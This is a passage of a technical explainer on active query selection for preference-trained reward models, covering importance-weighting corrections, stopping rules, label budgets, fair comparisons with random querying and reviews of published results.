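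The standard correction gives less weight to questions that were more likely to be chosen. If a single question is drawn from a pool of N with probability q, its loss is multiplied by 1/(Nq), which makes the weighted loss equal the pool average in expectation. Suppose a rule draws 21 and 23 °C with probability 40% each and splits the other 20% equally among the remaining nine temperatures. The weights are 0.23 for the first two and 4.1 for the others.

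Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, adapt this idea to a loop that never asks the same question twice. If the engineer collects M labels in total and draws question m with probability qₘ from those still left, its weight is

vₘ = 1 + ((N − M)/(N − m)) · (1/((N − m + 1)qₘ) − 1)

Random querying gives every question a weight of 1. The correction works only if every remaining question has some chance of being selected, so it fails for a rule that always picks the top-scoring question. The engineer can instead turn the scores into selection probabilities, or pick a question at random a fixed share of the time and the top-scoring one otherwise.

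Under the second option, reweighting can leave the estimate noisy. If the pool has 1,000 questions and 100 are labeled, with one pick in ten made at random, the roughly ten random questions carry about 95% of the total weight. The corrected estimate is unbiased but nearly as noisy as an estimate from those ten alone. A separate random test set is simpler and usually better.

Farquhar and colleagues found that correcting the loss used for training helped linear regression on curved data, where the best line depends on which points count most. With a neural network of about 80,000 parameters, the correction left test results similar or slightly worse. Their explanation is that a flexible network fits its training answers too closely, which makes its training loss too low, while asking hard questions raises it. These two biases partly cancel, so removing only one can make results worse.

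Weighted fitting is a good choice for a reward model with a large error floor, as long as the pool resembles the outcomes the model will score, but not for a flexible network. A model of the right form needs no correction if the questions are varied enough.

Data chosen for one model may have gaps when used to fit another. Ratings at 21 and 23 °C work well for locating a single peak of known height, but they would inform only two of the eleven values in a model with a separate value for each temperature. Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2019 observation that an actively chosen data set becomes tied to the algorithm that chose it, and that data sets often stay in use longer than algorithms. The training schedule also affects which questions are selected. After Omar and colleagues switched from fresh fits to continuation, the questions selected overlapped little with those selected under fresh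 fits throughout, although the final accuracy was similar.

Anyone who may reuse the answers should therefore store the selection probabilities with them and mark which answers came from randomly selected queries. Before relying on old answers, they can fit the new model to the answers from the deliberately chosen queries and test it on the answers from the random ones. A much higher loss on the random queries suggests that the chosen ones lack information needed to fit the new model.

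### When to stop

A low query score is not enough reason to stop, because all the candidate models may have converged to the same wrong local optimum. The engineer also needs a test set of questions drawn at random before the loop begins, whose answers are never used to fit the models or choose further questions. Checking the test set repeatedly and stopping at the best result would make that result too optimistic, so the engineer should decide in advance when to check it.

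Measuring disagreement between restarts requires no labels. After each batch, the engineer compares the fresh fits' predicted choice probabilities over the pool, both with each other and with those from the previous batch. Predictions can change little in a single round by chance, for example because the batch was uninformative. Omar and colleagues face the same problem when deciding when to stop refitting from scratch, so they wait for two or three rounds in a row with little change. Their rule requires accuracy to change by less than 0.5 percentage points, measured on 477 to 1,596 validation labels outside the 1,000-label budget. A small project can't spare that many extra labels, but it can measure changes in predictions on unlabelled questions.

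A few random questions in every batch help detect regions that all the fits get wrong. If such a region makes up 10% of the pool, 20 random questions have an 88% chance of including at least one from it. The engineer should record the model's prediction for each question before adding the answer to the training data.

The loop can stop when the restarts have agreed for several rounds and answers to the randomly chosen queries occur about as often as the model predicts. If the restarts agree but these answers keep contradicting them, the model probably has an error floor or the searches share a bad basin, and more queries chosen by the same score may not help. If the restarts keep disagreeing, there is still something to ask about, even if test accuracy has stopped rising.

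### A budget of 200 labels

Suppose the engineer can afford 200 comparisons for a small reward network. A reasonable division is:

| Use | Labels |
|---|---|
| Random test set | 50 |
| Random first sample | 40 |
| Chosen questions, in ten batches of nine | 90 |
| Random checks, two with each batch | 20 |

The first sample has a 95% chance of including any given kind of question that makes up at least 7% of the pool. The engineer fits the model to this sample from several starting points, then evaluates it on the test set for the first time. Random guessing would get 32 or more of the 50 answers right only about 3% of the time, so 32 is a sensible threshold for starting active selection. If the model scores lower, the next batch should be random too.

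Even a perfect model can miss this mark. In the thermostat example with a favourite of 22 °C, many random pairs contain two unpleasant rooms, so the true reward function predicts only 70% of the answers and would miss the mark about one time in seven. Asking a few test questions twice, as recommended earlier, helps to detect this case.

In each of the ten rounds, the engineer then adds nine chosen questions and two random ones, and runs the continued and fresh fits. If the model's predicted choices have an average probability of 80%, about four of the 20 random checks should contradict its predictions. If its probabilities were right, eight or more would do so only about 3% of the time. If the restarts settle early, the engineer can stop and use the remaining labels for a larger test set.

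For a model with accuracy p on n test questions, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.75 and n = 50, the standard error is 6.1 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 63% to 87%. That is enough to detect a badly wrong model but not to tell 75% from 80%. Reducing the standard error to 2.5 points would take 300 test labels, more than the whole budget.

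The test set also leaves fewer labels for fitting. Using all 200 instead of 150 would lower the typical error by about 13% if the model has the right form and the search finds the right basin, but the engineer would then have little independent evidence that either condition holds. After recording the final accuracy, she can add the test answers and refit once more, keeping the new fit only if its predictions over the pool stay close to those of the model she tested.

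## Testing active selection against random selection

Choosing queries at random takes no computation, so a query score is worth using only if it beats random selection. In published comparisons, some researchers find that a good score more than halves the number of labels needed, and others find no benefit. The results differ partly because the tasks differ and partly because researchers run the test in different ways.

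### A fair test

In a fair test, the rules differ only in the questions they choose. That takes some care:

1. Give every rule the same model, penalty, starting weights and refitting schedule. Active selection often comes with an ensemble, which can change the predictions whatever the questions are. Clarke therefore tested random querying both with and without an ensemble. In a small grid world the ensemble seemed to make random querying worse, so the apparent benefit of active selection depended on which version served as the baseline.
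2. Use the same first sample and the same pool. In a simulation, fix the answers in advance too, so that the simulated person answers a given question the same way under every rule.
3. Count all the labels, including those that went into tuning the rule or deciding when to start it.
4. Test on randomly drawn questions, and report easy and hard ones separately.
5. Repeat the whole comparison many times with different random seeds.
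6. Report what it cost to choose the questions.

Step 5 usually needs more runs than researchers can easily do. Clarke had to average 40 runs of the pole-balancing task to get a usable standard error. Suppose a model's accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and active selection adds 2 points on average. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gain at the 5% significance level, the engineer needs about 36 independent runs per rule. If the runs are paired so that both rules share the first sample, pool and starting weights, and their results have a correlation of 0.7, about a dozen pairs are enough.

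Zhao and Jun ran this comparison well, using 50 seeds and a new 80/20 split of the data for each. They also tested the reward models on a second task, picking the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts outside the query pool. Every method chose from the same eight responses, and two other reward models evaluated the choices.

For step 6, suppose random querying needs n_R labels to reach some error and active querying needs n_A. If a label costs c and choosing one question costs s, active selection is cheaper when

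(n_R − n_A)c > n_A s

This depends heavily on who gives the labels. *ActiveDPO* (2025) argues that good human labels usually cost far more than the computing needed to select them, which makes the condition easy to meet. But its own labels, like those in many of these studies, came from a reward model, and such labels are cheap.

The same result can also seem large or small depending on how researchers report it. If the error falls as one over the square root of the number of labels, a selection rule that lowers the error by 10% with the same number of labels also needs 19% fewer labels to reach the same error.

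### Games and simulated robots

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reported the first large test with neural networks. The researchers trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on rewards learned from comparisons between clips one to two seconds long. Three networks predicted the answer to each comparison. The researchers drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and asked about the pairs on which the three predictions varied most.

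They then replaced this rule with random choice and kept the three networks, so the test satisfied the first requirement above. Each run used simulated, error-free answers, with 700 on the robot tasks (five runs) and 5,500 on the games (three runs). The selection rule made the agent perform worse on some tasks. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, say it improved performance on around three-quarters of them. The test covered 15 tasks, and if the rule made no difference, 11 or more would still favour it about 6% of the time.

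The test measured how well the trained agent performed, so luck in training added noise to the comparison. The pool of clips also changed during each run, because the agent producing them was learning from the current reward model. This change matters, because in another experiment in the same study, the results were poor when the researchers asked all their questions at the start of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies.

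Christiano and colleagues estimate that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for one Atari run cost about $25. A selection rule that doubled the computing cost would have had to save about 70% of the labels to break even.

Clarke found that the mixed results depend on how often informative clips occur. In the simplest grid world, the agent has to reach a goal square, and 17% of the clips from an agent that moved at random had a reward of +1. Active selection did not beat random querying there, though Clarke ran the comparison only once. Clarke then put a square of lava near the goal, which left only about 1% of clips with a positive reward. Selecting queries by information gain now took fewer labels than random querying, averaged over three runs.

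A rough calculation shows why the rarity of positive rewards matters. Suppose we choose five questions each round from 50 candidate pairs, as in some of Clarke's pole-balancing experiments. The table gives the chance that at least one pair includes a clip with a positive reward.

| Share of clips with a positive reward | Five random pairs | All 50 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 84% | almost 100% |
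| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

In the first row, random querying nearly always finds such a clip, so active selection has little to add. In the second row, selecting clips by a good score can find ones that random querying would usually miss. In the last row, the pool contains no such clips, so a larger pool or a better way of generating clips would help more.

### An ensemble with a shared start

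Gleave and Irving tested active selection on a language reward model with 417 million parameters. The model scored summaries of Reddit posts, and people supplied the labels. Each selection rule could choose up to 4,096 comparisons to label from a training set of about 93,000. It chose each one from 16 drawn at random.

The experiment compared choosing pairs at random with three other rules. One picked the pair closest to a predicted tie. Another picked the pair whose predicted choice probabilities varied most across an ensemble of reward models. The third, Thompson sampling, drew one model from the ensemble at random and picked the pair for which that model predicted the highest reward. Over five seeds, none of the three rules produced a significantly more accurate reward model than random choice. The same was true with 1,024 labels and on a separate test set of news summaries.

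To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained a model on all the human labels and treated its predictions as the true choice probabilities. They then compared a new ensemble's error on each pair with the disagreement among its members. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement predicted error poorly. The members all started from the same pretrained language model, with only their final layers initialized differently, and each trained on a different random half of the data. Gleave and Irving suspect that the shared starting point made the members too similar.

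The correlation of 0.36 between disagreement and error is weak, but it should still help. If the two followed a joint normal distribution, the pair with the most disagreement out of 16 would have an error about 0.65 standard deviations above the average. Always picking the pair with the largest error would give 1.77. So the rule probably selected pairs that the model predicted worse than usual, and either training on them helped little or the gain was too small to detect.

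Five seeds are too few to detect a small gain. Gleave and Irving trained a model of the same size on the full data set, and its accuracy was 61.8% (95% interval ±3 points). If the actively trained models varied as much from seed to seed, the difference between two selection rules would have to reach about 3.5 points to be significant.

They also point out that random querying may be hard to improve on in a task as narrow as summarization, and that testing on a fixed pool of existing summaries may understate the benefit of active learning. A system that could write new pairs of summaries to ask about might do better.

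### Simulated users with nonlinear rewards

Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, report one of the clearest gains. They simulated 30 users of a robot that assists movement, such as an exoskeleton. Each setting of the robot's controller produces eight measured outcomes, and the user's reward is a nonlinear function of them. At the start, the learner doesn't know how settings affect outcomes or how outcomes determine reward. For each query, the robot runs a new setting and the user says whether it was better than the previous one.

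Park and Collins compared random settings with two active rules. One chooses the setting with the highest information gain, based on its predicted outcomes. The other, which they call Boundary Lookahead, works in three steps:

1. Collect 32 settings whose comparison with the previous setting would be informative.
2. For each candidate question, update the models for both possible answers and compute the average information gain that would remain across the 32 settings.
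3. Ask the question that is expected to reduce this average most.

The lookahead rule therefore prefers an answer that would settle many open comparisons. Cohn and colleagues' average-variance rule, described earlier, has the same aim.

The table shows how many queries each rule needed to reduce the reward model's error rate on held-out pairs to 10%. Park and Collins assume that each query takes the user two minutes.

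| Rule | Queries | User's time | Time to compute the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 958 | 31.9 hours | none |
| Information gain | 563 | 18.8 hours | 7 minutes |
| Lookahead | 413 | 13.8 hours | 8 minutes |

Here, eight minutes of computing to select queries saves 18 hours of a person's time. The query counts come from the average learning curves of the 30 users. For the comparisons between individual users, Park and Collins extrapolated any run that had not reached 10% error after 1,000 queries. Random querying needed 958 queries on average to reach that level, so many of its runs probably needed extrapolation.

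The number of queries saved depends on which pairs are in the test. The main test gives equal weight to four ranges of reward difference, starting at 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Park and Collins kept only pairs whose rewards differed by at least 0.08, the lookahead rule reached 10% error after about 50 queries. On the easiest pairs, choosing queries by information gain did worse than choosing them at random.

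Information gain also lost its advantage as the number of outcomes grew, and at the highest number tested it needed more queries than random selection. Park and Collins think it chose queries in parts of the outcome space with little data, where the candidate rewards simply extrapolated differently. The lookahead rule kept its advantage throughout.

More noise increased the number of queries needed under every rule, but it also increased the relative advantage of the active rules. The simulated users were still fairly consistent. At the standard noise level, they reversed a true difference of 0.02 in 24% of answers and a difference of 0.08 in 0.2%. The person in the thermostat example, with β = 3, would reverse these differences in 48.5% and 44% of answers, so learning from someone that inconsistent would take far more than 413 queries.

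The form of the reward model limited what selection could achieve. When the lookahead rule chose the questions, a Gaussian process kept improving, but a linear model stopped improving before it reached 10% error. Leaving out an outcome the user cared about also raised the error sharply, while adding irrelevant outcomes did only modest harm.

Park and Collins have not yet tried the method on real people, and their default simulated rewards came from the same kind of Gaussian process that the learner used. When they drew rewards from three other families, including random neural networks, the method's error after 1,000 queries stayed between 6% and 8%. This result supports the learning method as a whole more than its advantage over random querying.

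### Recent tests on language reward models

Since Gleave and Irving's study, active selection has done better on language reward models that keep the pretrained features frozen. Shen and colleagues' method and Zhao and Jun's method, both described earlier, each beat the alternatives they were tested against.

*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) reports a gain at a much larger scale. A process reward model scores each step of a worked solution instead of the whole answer. From a pool of over a million items, the researchers kept those that their method classified as informative. They trained one model on 256,000 of these and another on 256,000 random items, using the same annotator for both. The first model did consistently better on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in solutions.

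However, both models continued from a checkpoint already trained with active selection. The test therefore shows that the retained items were better for training that checkpoint further, but leaves open how a model trained only on random items from the start would have compared.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) claims the largest saving in labels. Its method trains a reward model and a language model together as comparisons arrive, and chooses queries using an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched standard offline training on 200,000. The paper also extrapolates that a million labels would match a billion, but this claim is much weaker because it goes far beyond the data.

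The tenfold saving is for the whole system. Besides scoring queries, the system differs from the offline method by collecting answers throughout training and adding a small positive amount to each reward signal. Christiano and colleagues had already found that collecting answers throughout training matters a great deal, so some of the saving may have little to do with the query score. Running the same online system with random queries would isolate the score's effect.

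A rule can also beat random selection for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. For example, if the pool contains responses from several language models, the rule might favour the stronger ones. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which compares random selection with several other rules, records how often each rule picks responses from each model. Other studies could add this check with little effort.

### Training a language model directly

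The most negative recent result is from *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which studied a different setting, direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses the Bradley–Terry loss, but infers a response's reward from how much more likely the model has become to write it since training began. In the online version, the model generates the responses as it trains.

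The experiments tested four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions. Other AI models acted as judges and supplied the labels. The active rule first picked the prompts on which the model was least certain what to write, then the pairs of responses with the largest difference in implied reward.

Active selection gave little or no consistent improvement over random selection in how often the judge preferred the trained model to the original. For Qwen3-1.7B, active selection did not differ significantly from random selection with one strong judge and did worse with another. It also made each cycle of querying and updating take about 20 times as long. Even when human labels are expensive, a selection rule that doesn't reduce the number of labels needed can't justify its extra computing cost.

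The one exception came when Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B for harmlessness. With random selection, some runs collapsed, and average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 10 to 12 percentage points, depending on the judge. With active selection, it changed by less than half a point. Active selection may therefore make fragile training more stable, although it didn't meaningfully raise the win rate.

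Oh and colleagues suggest two reasons for the result. Pretraining already gives the models most of what they need, so choosing questions carefully adds little. And because the responses come from the current model, almost any pair is useful. They caution that they tried only one active strategy, no model above 7 billion parameters and a limited range of prompts.

The choice of strategy is a serious limitation of the study. The strategy's second step favours pairs with a large predicted difference, but the answers to these pairs are predictable and so carry little information. Selecting by most of the scores in the earlier sections would avoid such pairs. The study is therefore good evidence against using this rule in DPO, but weak evidence about information gain in a separately trained reward model.

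### Why the results differ

Strong pretrained features alone can't explain the split in results. Shen et al. and Zhao and Jun also used pretrained features, and their selection rules worked. They computed uncertainty only for a final linear layer, where the formulas are reliable. Gleave and Irving fine-tuned the whole network and had to use an ensemble to estimate uncertainty.

Poor uncertainty estimates are the explanation with the most direct support, because Gleave and Irving measured them. A plausible cause of the poor estimates is that all the ensemble members were fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. This fits the earlier finding that image classifiers with shared early training make more similar predictions, and in Zhou and Biyik's experiment, choosing queries by information gain clearly helped an ensemble of small networks. But none of these studies compared reward models fine-tuned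 from one pretrained model with those fine-tuned from several. Gleave and Irving's results show that adding members helps even with a shared start, and they speculate that thousands might be enough.

Noise has opposite effects on different selection rules. Gleave and Irving attribute the failure of their simplest rule to noisy near-ties. Information gain discounts such questions, which may be why its advantage grew with noise in Park and Collins's simulation. But near-ties can't fully explain Gleave and Irving's result, because their rule based on ensemble disagreement also failed, even though it should discount near-ties too.

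The richness of the pool probably matters in every setting, and an engineer can check it before building a complex selection method. Gleave and Irving propose taking data that already have labels and repeatedly adding the pair that most improves held-out accuracy. If even this procedure, which uses the labels to choose pairs, barely beats random selection, a practical score is unlikely to help much. The final comparison needs a separate test set, because the procedure has already used the held-out set to choose pairs.

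### Are local minima to blame?

None of these studies isolates local minima as the reason active selection fails. Park and Collins's reward model is a weighted sum of 256 fixed random features, so fitting it is a convex problem for a given sharpness of choice. Zhao and Jun's model is also linear in its weights. Clarke came closest, and found that refitting from new random weights reduced the number of labels needed. But refitting this way also helped random querying, and Clarke didn't vary the number of starts.

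An experiment could settle the question by comparing three query rules while changing only the number of restarts. The first rule would choose queries at random, the second would be a local rule that scores queries using the single best fit, and the third would score them by information gain across several fits. The people answering would be simulated, with a small neural network as their true reward.

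1. For each run, give all the rules the same first sample, pool and prearranged answers.
2. Run the local rule with 1, 5 and 25 random starts at every refit. Use nested sets of starts, so that the 25 include the 5.
3. Run information gain with 5 and 25 starts, but compute the score from at most five of the fits in both cases. Otherwise a gain might come from having more candidates instead of a better search.
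4. When the labels run out, refit every model from 200 starts and test it on the same random questions. The results then reflect the questions each rule chose and not the luck of its last search.
5. Repeat everything with a reward that is linear in its parameters. Restarts should make no difference there, so any effect would point to a mistake in the experiment.

Random querying needs only one data set per run because its questions don't depend on the fitted model. The effect of restarts is therefore the difference in results between running the same active rule with few starts and with many.

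Both active rules are necessary because local minima can cause two different problems. The search may miss the best fit, which more starts can correct. Or several fits may match the answers equally well, as in the mirror-peak example. More starts can find the other fits, but a rule that uses only one of them can still keep asking the same question. The expected results are:

| Cause of the failure | Local rule with more starts | Information gain with more starts |
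|---|---|---|
| The search misses the best fit | improves | improves |
| Several fits match the answers equally well | little change | improves |
| Noise, a poor pool or an unsuitable score | little change | little change |

At each refit, the experiment should also record how far the loss is above the lowest loss found from 200 starts on the same answers. If a single start nearly always reaches that lowest loss, this rules out the first row for that task. The engineer should then check whether several of the 200 fits have almost the same loss but make different predictions, which is the condition for the second row.
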